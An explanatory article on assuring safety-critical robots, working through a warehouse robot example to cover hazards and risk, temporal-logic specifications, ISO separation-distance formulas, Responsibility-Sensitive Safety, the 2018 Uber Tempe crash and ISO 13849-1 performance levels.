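# Safety-critical robots: how they are specified, verified and certified

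## What makes a robot safety-critical, and what assurance means

A safety-critical robot is one that can injure someone, either because it fails or because it works correctly in the wrong situation. Factory arms, warehouse vehicles, humanoids, driverless cars, drones and surgical machines can all be safety-critical, depending on the use as much as on the machine. For example, an industrial arm strong enough to break a wrist endangers nobody in a locked, empty room. Software can injure people when it drives motors. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for radioactive and other hazardous sites, gives this link to the physical world as the reason autonomous robots are so often safety-critical.

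Such a robot needs assurance before it starts work among people. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and also the work that produces this confidence. Much of the practice was developed for machines that repeated one written program behind a fence. Many newer robots move among people, do tasks that nobody listed beforehand, or run on networks trained on data. It is unclear how much of the older practice applies to them.

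### Harm, hazard and risk

For example, a wheeled robot with an arm might bring parts to a worker in a shared warehouse aisle. Its top speed is 1.5 m/s, its brakes slow it at 2 m/s², and they start to slow it 0.2 seconds after a person comes within range of its scanner. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers during the reaction time plus the distance it covers while braking, v·t + v²/(2a). At top speed, that is 0.30 m plus 0.56 m, or 0.86 m, and the stop takes 0.95 seconds.

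Harm means injury or damage to health, and many standards add damage to property and the environment. Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017), in *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, also count psychological harm, and *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) argues that policymakers need to consider effects on people beyond physical safety. Most engineering methods still deal with bodily injury, for which engineers can state limits in newtons and metres per second.

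A hazard is a source or situation that can lead to harm. The warehouse robot's hazards include the moving base, the gripper, a part that might fall from it, and the narrowing gap between the arm and a steel rack. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of its proposal for a new machinery law, define a danger zone as any zone in or around a machine where a person's health or safety is at risk. An exposed person is anyone wholly or partly inside that zone. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The gripper is still a hazard when the aisle is empty, but the risk is far lower because harm is less likely.

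*Safety Issues in Human-Robot Interactions*, an older survey by Vasic and Billard, reports an analysis of 32 accidents in which operators were injured in 72% of cases, maintenance workers in 19% and programmers in 9%. Vasic and Billard attribute the differences between these groups to time spent near the robot and to expertise, since operators learn only the routine situations. Pinching, where the robot traps someone against an object, accounted for 56% of injuries and appeared more serious than impact, which accounted for the rest. The sample is small, and a shared aisle also exposes visitors who have had no training.

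Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. It does not mean zero risk, and somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable.

### Why a reliable robot can be unsafe

Reliability is the probability that a system does its required job for a stated time under stated conditions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) writes, "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Her reason is that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, so no component can be safe on its own.

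Suppose the warehouse robot's route passes a blind corner where the scanner cannot detect a person until they are 0.5 m away, and the robot needs 0.86 m to stop. It may complete every delivery for a year with every part working perfectly, but the first time someone is standing just past the corner as it arrives, it will hit them at about 1.2 m/s. If instead the scanner is poor and fails its self-test thirty times a shift, and the brakes hold the robot each time until someone resets it, deliveries run late all day but nobody gets hurt.

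The second robot can do this because standing still is usually a safe state in an aisle, meaning a condition the robot can enter and hold without unacceptable risk. An aircraft in flight can't rely on stopping. In the worst case described in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, an unmanned aircraft that loses its radio link becomes an "uncontrolled missile", so an onboard fallback system has to take over.

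Dependability covers both properties. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, by Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, belongs to a research tradition in which dependability means the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (2022) lists reliability and safety as separate attributes of dependability, along with availability, integrity and maintainability. It also reproduces a European scale of robot dependability from 0 to 7, which puts "fails safe" at level 2, below failure recovery and graceful degradation. That order makes sense as a ranking of how well the robot keeps working, but it would mislead as a ranking of safety, because the slow robot with the bad scanner sits near the bottom.

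Reliability and safety are not entirely separate. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, written by a practitioner with more than thirty years in reliability work, accepts Leveson's examples but maintains that a reliable operation is inherently safer. This is plainly true of the parts that a protective stop depends on, and standards grade the reliability of those parts in performance levels from a to e. Constant false stops also tempt staff to tape over the sensor. But a more reliable gripper motor does not make the robot safer for the person at the blind corner.

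### The layers of a robot

Engineers usually divide a robot's hardware and software into layers. This matters for safety because an error in one layer can reach the motors through other layers that are working properly.

| Layer | Job in the warehouse robot | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Laser scanner and cameras measure the surroundings | Dust on the scanner window shortens its range |
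| State estimation | Software combines measurements into position, speed and the whereabouts of people | Wheel slip puts the estimated position 30 cm off |
| Planning | Software selects the route and the next action | The route runs through a gap that a worker is about to enter |
| Control | Software turns the route into motor commands, many times a second | A badly tuned controller overshoots and the arm swings wide |
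| Actuators | Motors, brakes and gripper move the robot | Worn brakes manage 1 m/s², and the stopping distance grows from 0.86 m to 1.43 m |
| Middleware | Software carries messages between the other programs | A scan arrives 0.3 seconds late, and the robot travels 0.45 m further before it brakes |

The best-known middleware is ROS, the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, it is a set of libraries and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system and lets separate programs exchange messages. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* notes that messages tend to be unencrypted because they need to be fast, and an attacker who can forge a scan can cause a collision.

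*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) shows how differently such faults behave. It reports experiments on a bolt-tightening robot with three kinds of fault: misalignment or jamming between tool and bolt, a wrong estimate of the bolt's position, and a failed driver unit. For misalignment, the experimenters compared runs with and without active compliance, a control method that lets the tool give way under force. The human operator noticed the wrong position estimate only when the tool was already moving to engage the bolt, and finished the job by remote control. Jamming doesn't fit well in any of the six rows above, because it arises from contact between the robot and its surroundings.

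Studies disagree about which layer fails most often. *Results of the Survey* (2017), based on answers from robot developers, lists hardware faults among the most frequent causes of failure. This contradicts an earlier study, possibly because the newer survey covered a wider range of applications.

### Three causes of harm

The first cause is a failed part, such as the worn brake. The second is a wrong design. Suppose the designers set the scanner to trigger the brakes when anyone comes within 1.0 m, because the robot stops in 0.86 m. They have assumed that the person stands still. If a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap closes in a third of a second and the robot hits her at about 1.2 m/s, even though every component works as designed.

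The third cause is a situation that nobody foresaw. For example, when a fire alarm empties a building, a robot might detect people all around it, make a protective stop as designed, and block the way out. Vasic and Billard describe similar real accidents, in which a colleague switched on a robot to test it and the robot started as intended, injuring maintenance workers inside its enclosure.

These causes are worth separating because they need different remedies. A second brake or scanner helps against failed parts but not against the 1.0 m error, because two working scanners with the same wrong setting both trigger too late. The options for unforeseen situations are to search harder for them beforehand, restrict where the robot works, and monitor it in operation. Vasic and Billard instead sort accidents into engineering errors, human mistakes and poor environmental conditions. Their first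 group includes both loose connections and programming bugs, which is reasonable for counting accidents but less helpful for choosing a remedy.

A wrong design can be hard to distinguish from an unforeseen situation. After the fire, it is easy to say that the designers should have considered fire alarms. A workable test is whether a competent team, using the methods available at the time, should have foreseen the situation.

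Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, make failures even harder to classify. A network trained to recognise workers from pictures of people standing up might miss one lying on the floor, even though no part broke and no programmer made a coding error. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* classes this sort of misrecognition as a software failure, but one could equally call it a design error in the choice of training data, or an unforeseen situation. The classification matters because it determines which team looks for the problem and at what stage.

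### Who checks what

A specification states exactly what the system must and must not do, and under what assumptions. Verification shows that the system meets its specification. Validation shows that the specification, and the system built to it, fit the real use. For example, if the specification requires a robot to stop within 1.0 m of detecting a person, a robot that stops in 0.86 m on the test floor passes verification. The specification still fails validation, because the example of the walking worker shows that stopping within 1.0 m does not protect people in this aisle.

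Vasic and Billard give an example from the version of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 that they had. It required software limits on a robot's motion, once set, to take effect at every power-up. A maker can verify this perfectly, but the limits protect nobody if the installer ignores the manual and never sets them.

The developer does most of the verification and much of the validation, but validation also needs the firm that installs the robot and the people who work in the aisle. The maker remains responsible. Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute for manufacturing, lists the maker's duties as reducing the risks, documenting the design process and telling users about the remaining hazards. An independent assessor, from another department or an outside firm, may then check the evidence for anything the developers missed.

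Certification is a formal statement, by a body with authority, that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. According to EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, the procedures in the annexes of the EU's machinery regulation include internal production control, which the maker carries out alone, and EU type-examination, in which a notified body examines the design. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated for third-party assessment. Regulators are public authorities that enforce the rules, and in some fields they must approve a system before anyone may use it. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* recommends that developers trace every requirement through the design and into the finished robot to make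 approval easier.

Each of these statements is only as good as the requirements behind it. A certificate for the 1.0 m stop would be accurate, but the robot would still run into the walking worker. For assurance, developers therefore also need to argue in a safety case that the requirements were the right ones.

### Programmed, frozen and changing robots

A programmed robot follows rules that engineers wrote. A second kind contains a trained neural network whose weights stay fixed in use. An adaptive system changes its behaviour during operation, through learning, tuning or reconfiguration.

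This has little to do with how independently the robot acts. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* illustrates independence with vacuum cleaners. An automatic one follows the same path every time, an adaptive one spends longer on dirty patches, and an autonomous one may put off cleaning because somebody is asleep. "Adaptive" here means little more than responding to feedback, as a thermostat does, rather than changing behaviour through learning. All three cleaners could run on fixed rules written by a person.

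Freezing the network ensures that the version in the aisle is the one that passed the tests, and the test results stay valid for that version until someone retrains it. However, engineers cannot read its rules as they can read a line of code that triggers a stop at 1.0 m, because its behaviour depends on millions of trained numbers. The white paper therefore recommends against connecting a learned classifier directly to the motors. A simpler "governor" that engineers can analyse should check the classifier's output first. In the warehouse, this could be a short program that compares the scanner's distance reading with the stopping distance and cuts the speed if necessary, regardless of the network's output. It would protect against collisions with objects the scanner can detect, but not against other hazards, such as a badly gripped part about to fall.

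European lawmakers have drawn similar distinctions. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning separately from ordinary safety software. Under the regulation the European Union then adopted, a safety component may be physical or digital, including software.

### What fences, known tasks and fixed software did

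For decades the main protection against industrial robots was to keep people away from them. Guiochet, Motet and colleagues (2007) observe in *Security systems in medical robotics* that safety problems with such robots came mainly from failures of the barriers and fences. Vasic and Billard describe the usual arrangement as a fence with a gate and an interlock that stops the robot when anyone opens the gate. Closing the gate does not restart the robot; someone must restart it from outside the fence, with every safeguard active.

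With the fence in place, engineers could set aside most questions about what the robot might do to a passer-by. It also helped that the robot followed predefined paths, so its task was known to the centimetre, and that its software did not change after testing. Where people did have to enter, the ISO 10218 of the time limited the robot to 0.25 m/s. At that speed the warehouse robot would stop within 7 cm, but each delivery would take six times as long. Vasic and Billard cite researchers who found the limit needlessly restrictive, and others who wanted a limit as low as 0.1 m/s for some work.

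Collaborative robots are arms that share a workspace with people, without a fence. They were entering the market when Villani, Pini and colleagues (2018) reviewed them in *Survey on Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Settings*, and many still repeat a known task with fixed software. Mobile robots have fewer safeguards still because, as Vasic and Billard point out, they have neither a workspace of their own nor trained staff around them. When Vasic and Billard wrote, no standard was dedicated to robots outside industry. Years later, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) still found, in *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, that robots among pedestrians had drawn far less attention than drones and driverless cars.

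By 2017, safety-critical robots had become a research subject of their own, and *Safety-critical advanced robots* (Guiochet, Machin and Waeselynck, 2017) surveyed it in the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. Other work from around that time suggests that the field had more problems than routine methods. *Results of the Survey* found that robot developers rarely used the fault-detection tools common in other high-availability systems. *Safety analysis and justification of human-robot interactions*, a thesis on robots that adapt to their surroundings and touch people, calls it "a real challenge" to justify confidence in such robots, and especially to certify them.

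Robot foundation models are large networks, trained on many tasks, that turn images and instructions into robot actions. When a robot uses one, its task is no longer known in advance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) contrasts these models with the robots of earlier research, which worked in a factory or laboratory where a person could step in and press the emergency stop. Outside those settings, there may be nobody near the button who knows what it does.

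The warehouse robot can lose all three supports one at a time. The programmed version already works without a fence, but its designers can still list every route it takes and every part it carries. They can no longer make that list if a frozen foundation model controls the arm and the worker can ask for whatever he needs. If the robot also adjusts its grip and routes from each day's experience, then by June it is no longer the same robot that underwent stopping tests in March.

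## Specifying what the robot must not do

Before anyone can run stopping tests on the warehouse robot, someone has to write down what counts as passing. The basic aim is that the robot must not hit the worker. No test can check this as worded, because it includes no distance, speed or deadline. It also doesn't define whether a worker who walks into the parked robot counts as hit.

### Finding out what could go wrong

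ISO 12100, the general international standard on risk assessment for machines, gives the usual order of work. The designers first set the machine's limits, meaning its tasks, users, space requirements and service life. They then identify the hazards, estimate each risk, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they reduce it, preferably by changing the design, otherwise with safeguards, and only as a last resort with warnings. In the aisle, they would lower the robot's top speed before adding a scanner, and add a scanner before putting a sign on the rack. They repeat the steps after each change, because a safeguard can create new hazards.

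ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, used to restate this procedure. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared its 2011 and 2025 editions. They found that the part for firms that install robots now refers to ISO 12100 for the general procedure and focuses on what the assessment has to cover. Its list of tasks grew from 10 to 22 and now includes software integration, reinstallation and disposal. The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because the robot alone does not determine how safe the work is. For example, a robot that delivers boxes of gloves must be assessed again before it delivers sheet metal.

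Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a common way to find hazards. An analyst lists every part, every way it can fail and the effect of each failure. Many teams then score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. Worn brakes might score 8 × 4 × 6 = 192, and a flickering status light 2 × 5 × 1 = 10. The product helps teams prioritize their work, but it is not a probability. FMEA is well suited to finding hazards like the worn brakes, but it is less likely to find the 1.0 m scanner setting, because no part failed there.

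Leveson's method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), treats accidents as inadequate control. Some controller, human or software, gives a wrong command or omits a necessary one, and the system enters a dangerous state. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands whom and what feedback returns. In the warehouse, fleet software sends jobs to the planner, the planner commands the motors, and a safety controller can override the planner with the brakes, using feedback from the scanner. For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it at the wrong moment. For the brake command, the unsafe control actions include these:

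- The safety controller brakes too late, or not at all, while the robot and a person approach each other.
- It releases the brakes while a person is still standing between the robot and a rack.
- It brakes and holds the robot in front of an exit during a fire.

The analysts then look for causes. A dusty scanner window, a late message and a trigger distance that is too short can all produce the first unsafe action, so they list the 1.0 m error alongside broken parts. STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on what the analysts include in the control structure. If they leave out the fire alarm, they may never identify the third unsafe action.

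### From a wish to a formula

The first unsafe control action translates into a requirement that the robot must stop in time whenever a person comes too close. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or within a time limit, it reads:

G ( d < D → F[0, T] v = 0 )

G means "at every moment", d is the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and D is the distance at which the robot has to react. The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true too". F[0, T] means "at some moment between now and T seconds from now", and v is the robot's speed. The whole formula means that at every moment, if a person is closer than D, the robot stops within T seconds. For the warehouse robot, T is 0.95 seconds, the time it takes to stop from top speed.

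This formula has a loophole. A robot that stops for an instant and then drives on into the worker satisfies it. The designers can close the loophole with W, "weak until", which means that the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or forever if that never happens:

G ( d < D → F[0, T] ( v = 0 W d ≥ D ) )

The robot must now stay still until the person is at least D away again. If she steps back before the deadline, the robot need not stop. This is acceptable because the robot will again have the full distance to stop in if she returns.

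Someone also has to specify the points from which d is measured. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes one method, in which engineers calculate the whole volume a robot might sweep through after a stop command, including the tool and any part attached to it. If the warehouse robot carries a metre-long rail, measuring from its base would give the wrong distance.

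Formulas like these are common in robotics research. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) collects examples that include temporal-logic requirements for pilotless aircraft, a driverless car in a city and a fire-fighting scenario. Few warehouse engineers write them by hand. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) describes FRET, a tool that translates requirements written in a restricted form of English into temporal logic. Language models can also draft formulas from ordinary English. A draft can easily contain the loophole above or omit the deadline and still look plausible, so somebody who understands the aisle has to check what the formula permits.

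### Where the 2.4 metres come from

The distance D comes from a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops according to how close people are. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 partly absorbed:

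S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance. The usual assumption is that a person walks at 1.6 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.95 = 1.52 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers while it reacts | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while it brakes | 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.56 m |
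| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor |
| Z_d, Z_r | Uncertainty in the positions of the person and the robot | Depends on the sensors and the robot |

The first three terms add up to 2.38 m before margins. The person's walking accounts for nearly two thirds of that distance, which is why the 1.0 m setting failed so badly.

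The margins need their own measurements. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, calculates C for a light curtain as 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d here is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres. A 30 mm curtain adds 128 mm. For a robot arm, *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a typical Z_r of 0.1 mm and neglects it. Z_r should not be neglected for a wheeled robot that reports its own position while ceiling cameras track the worker, because it would then include the full 30 cm error from wheel slip.

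The formula also requires a known stopping time. If worn brakes provide only 1 m/s² of deceleration, the required distance rises from 2.38 m to 4.15 m. The stopping time of the humanoid in the feasibility study is harder to establish because it depends on the control policy that keeps the robot balanced and on where it is in its stride. The study therefore uses the longest stopping time measured, restricts the robot's waypoints and speed, and presents the result as a bounded value without claiming a certified distance.

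*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) states that the actual distance S must always be at least S_p. Because S_p shrinks as the robot slows, this condition amounts to a speed limit that falls as a person approaches. At half its top speed, 0.75 m/s, the warehouse robot needs only 1.21 m. Even at very low speed, it needs 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m plus margins, because the worker keeps walking while the robot reacts. Under this requirement, the robot cannot put a part into anyone's hand while the robot is moving. It has to stop short and let the worker reach for the part, or the designers have to permit contact within set limits of force and pressure.

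The assumption about the worker's speed can be criticized as both too cautious and not cautious enough. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard filters that assume a constant human velocity predict the minimum distance poorly and stop the robot unnecessarily. The paper's method also uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person will get during a worst-case stop. This could prevent many stops in a busy aisle, but safety would then depend on measuring acceleration correctly. However, 1.6 m/s is a walking pace, and a worker running at 3 m/s would need a separation of 3.71 m.

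### The operational design domain, and harm without a fault

The 2.4 m figure is valid for a dry, level floor, a top speed of 1.5 m/s and people who walk. These conditions make up the robot's operational design domain, which is the places, weather, speeds and people its designers built it for. A useful description of the domain is specific enough for someone to notice when the robot has left it, such as "no liquid on the floor, at least 100 lux of light, no forklifts in the aisle" rather than "normal warehouse conditions". The designers also have to decide who or what will notice. If wet floors are outside the domain but the robot can't detect them, the staff have to check for them.

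Harm can also occur inside the domain when every part is working. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, addresses this problem as "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm caused by a function whose specification or performance is inadequate for some situation, including misuse that the designers could reasonably have foreseen. A camera may perform exactly as specified in its data sheet and still fail to detect a worker against low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. Developers try to make the known hazardous ones safe and to find the unknown ones before customers encounter them.

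### A specification for driving

The idea predates the standard. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) distinguish functional safety, which concerns faults, from "nominal" safety, which concerns whether a fault-free car makes safe decisions. They argue that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot prevent its neighbours from hitting it. Their proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires only that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It expresses five rules mathematically, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken".

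For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst within limits. The rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s² (illustrative values), the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m.

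If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to brake at b_min or harder after the response time until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction. The car starts in a safe situation, and d_min is defined to leave room for the proper response, so the car gets from each safe moment to the next without a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

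The main objection is that b_max has to be assumed, because the rear car cannot detect how hard the front car can brake. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² where the rule assumed 8, the rear car can hit it at 6.3 m/s while obeying the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof then fails. Setting b_max to infinity would remove the problem, but the gap would grow to 65 m and traffic would not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, which makes sense because safer values increase congestion and carmakers have an interest in the choice. Ice causes a similar problem for b_min, although the model allows different values for different road conditions.

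Another objection is that avoiding blame is a weaker goal than avoiding harm. In the warehouse, the separation formula makes the robot solely responsible for avoiding a collision. If the robot's designers instead assumed, in the spirit of RSS, that a worker notices the robot and stops within 0.5 s, the required distance would fall from 2.38 m to 1.66 m, and the robot could hit a worker who was looking at her phone. Factory standards have good reason not to treat that as her fault.

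### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static, then along the next lane |
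| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not account for her steady movement across the road. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as static. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

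The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the pedestrian would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 m/s². The design then suppressed braking for one second, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and did not allow full braking if it would only soften a collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it struck the pedestrian. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

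The car was inside its operational design domain. Uber had limited testing to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and most weather, with no restriction on night driving. None of these limits dealt with what people might do on the road. The crossing was foreseeable. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company trained its operators for this hazard but did not cover it in the software's requirements. That omission was a design error by the test of what a competent team should have foreseen.

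Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for which command took priority if both systems braked. STPA is designed to expose this kind of conflict between two controllers. Uber later changed the radar frequency and agreed on priorities with Volvo. It also made the software keep an object's track when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. This suggests that the changes would have prevented this crash, but gives little evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

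### What counts as a person

The phrase "nearest person" in the warehouse formula is similarly hard to define. A programmer can define 2.4 m exactly, but nobody has exactly defined how a person looks to a camera. Himmelsbach and colleagues list measurable properties that might separate people from machines: temperature, size, weight, number of legs, heartbeat and breath. None is sufficient on its own. For example, they estimate that a worker puts 25 to 60 kg on each foot and an automated vehicle puts 50 to 200 kg on each wheel. These ranges overlap, and the overlap grows when the worker walks and puts all her weight on one foot. The team chose thermal cameras, which detected a person up to 4 m away, but clothes and helmets weaken the signal.

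Distinguishing transport vehicles from people would make the robot more efficient, because existing systems treat a passing vehicle as a person and make the robot slow or stop for it. That error delays the robot by a few seconds, but the opposite error can result in someone losing a leg. A requirement for the classifier should therefore limit how often it mistakes people for vehicles far more tightly than the reverse.

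Deep learning replaces an explicit definition with a network trained on examples. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses such networks with the separation formula, and notes that the delays must include the software's worst-case running time. The formula has terms for a late or imprecise position, but none for a person the network misses altogether. When that happens, d is measured to someone further away, or to nobody, and the robot can hit the missed person while still satisfying the formula. The network's specification therefore has to be statistical. It could set a maximum miss rate for people who are standing, crouching, lying down, sitting in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a pallet, at each distance and in each kind of light, although such a list will always omit some cases.

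A more cautious option is to drop the word "person" and require the robot to stop for any object it cannot identify as harmless. To work in Tempe, such a rule would have had to cover moving objects of every class and preserve their tracking histories. The drawback in the warehouse is that the robot would stop for drifting plastic sheet.

### Whether an open environment can be specified

Some engineers and philosophers conclude from such cases that nobody can fully specify a robot for an open environment. They argue that a specification refers to a finite set of concepts and assumptions, and that an open environment will sooner or later produce a situation that violates an assumption or fits none of the concepts. A robot can therefore meet its specification and still injure someone. Luckcuck calls the difference between the designers' model of the environment and the real world the "reality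 gap", and considers the environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems.

A specification can state a general rule instead of listing situations. "Stop if anyone comes within 2.4 m" covers a visitor, a dancer and someone in a costume. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar argument against trying to enumerate every driving scenario, because a car can become overfitted to the list and passing it is weak evidence about other scenarios. But general rules also rest on assumptions. The 2.4 m rule fails for the worker running at 3 m/s, and during a fire the rule itself causes the harm.

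Another approach is to narrow the environment until the assumptions hold, with a marked aisle, trained staff and a speed limit. This works, but it sacrifices the flexibility the owner bought the robot for. A third approach is to write the assumptions down and have the robot or its operators check them in use, so that a running worker triggers an earlier stop, though this can only help with assumptions that somebody knew they were making.

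The argument seems right about completeness. Partial specifications are still useful, because the 2.4 m rule prevents a common and serious kind of accident even though it cannot prevent all accidents. The rule also works fairly well when the robot's behaviour is learned rather than programmed. If a foundation model chooses the robot's tasks, the stopping distance stays the same as long as the speed, brakes, load and sensors do. Other hazards are harder to put into a formula. A worker might ask the robot for "something to clean this with", and the model might choose a solvent that reacts with what is already on the bench and gives off toxic fumes. To forbid that in advance, the designers would need a list of dangerous combinations, and the robot would have to recognise every substance on the bench.

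## Safety functions, reliability targets and the safe state

The 2.4 m rule protects the worker only if the robot follows it every time she steps into the aisle, even when a relay sticks or a cable breaks. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such failures, and it is the oldest quantitative part of robot assurance. Its practitioners estimate how often the equipment that should stop a machine will fail to do so, and compare the estimate with a target.

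### Detection, evaluation and reaction

A safety function is a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk, such as the warehouse robot's protective stop. Engineers describe the stop as a chain in which the scanner detects a person, a safety controller evaluates the distance, and the brakes react, so the robot keeps moving if any of the three fails.

The planner, the fleet software and any network that decides which part to fetch are outside the chain, so they need no reliability grade as long as they cannot interfere with it. *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), gives the usual conditions: ordinary software must not overwrite safety-related variables, and safety signals must always take priority. An owner can therefore replace the planner with a foundation model without changing the scanner, controller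 or brakes, or their failure rates.

Deciding what belongs in the chain takes judgement. In one of DGUV's examples, opening a guard door stops five drives, although only two of them could hurt someone standing at that door. The combined failure rate of all five may exceed the target, so the guide recommends counting only those two. Suppose each drive on the warehouse robot contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The two wheel drives and six arm joints total 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, but the wheel drives alone total 4 × 10⁻⁸, which falls in a better grade. The designers can justify the lower figure only for people the arm cannot reach.

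The target depends on whether the injury would be slight or serious without the safety function, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Exposure counts as frequent if it happens more than once every 15 minutes or for over a twentieth of the operating time. In the aisle, the injury could be serious and people are there all the time, so the required performance level is d if a worker can usually see the robot and step aside, and e if she is bending over a box with her back turned. The designers may lower the target by one level if dangerous events are improbable, for example because comparable machines have a good accident record.

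### From failure rates to a performance level

The grades are based on PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it prevents the safety function from working, so a scanner fault that stops the robot doesn't count. The bands below come from the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 62061, its counterpart for machinery, use safety integrity levels (SILs) instead.

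| Performance level | PFHD | One dangerous failure in | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The figures in years are for one machine running day and night. A thousand warehouse robots working 4,000 hours a year each would accumulate 4 million hours a year, so the owner should expect four dangerous failures a year at 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one every two and a half years at 10⁻⁷. In a busy aisle, somebody would probably walk in front of the faulty robot within minutes. The bands apply to functions in frequent use. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) points out that the standard leaves functions that operate less than once a year to IEC 61508.

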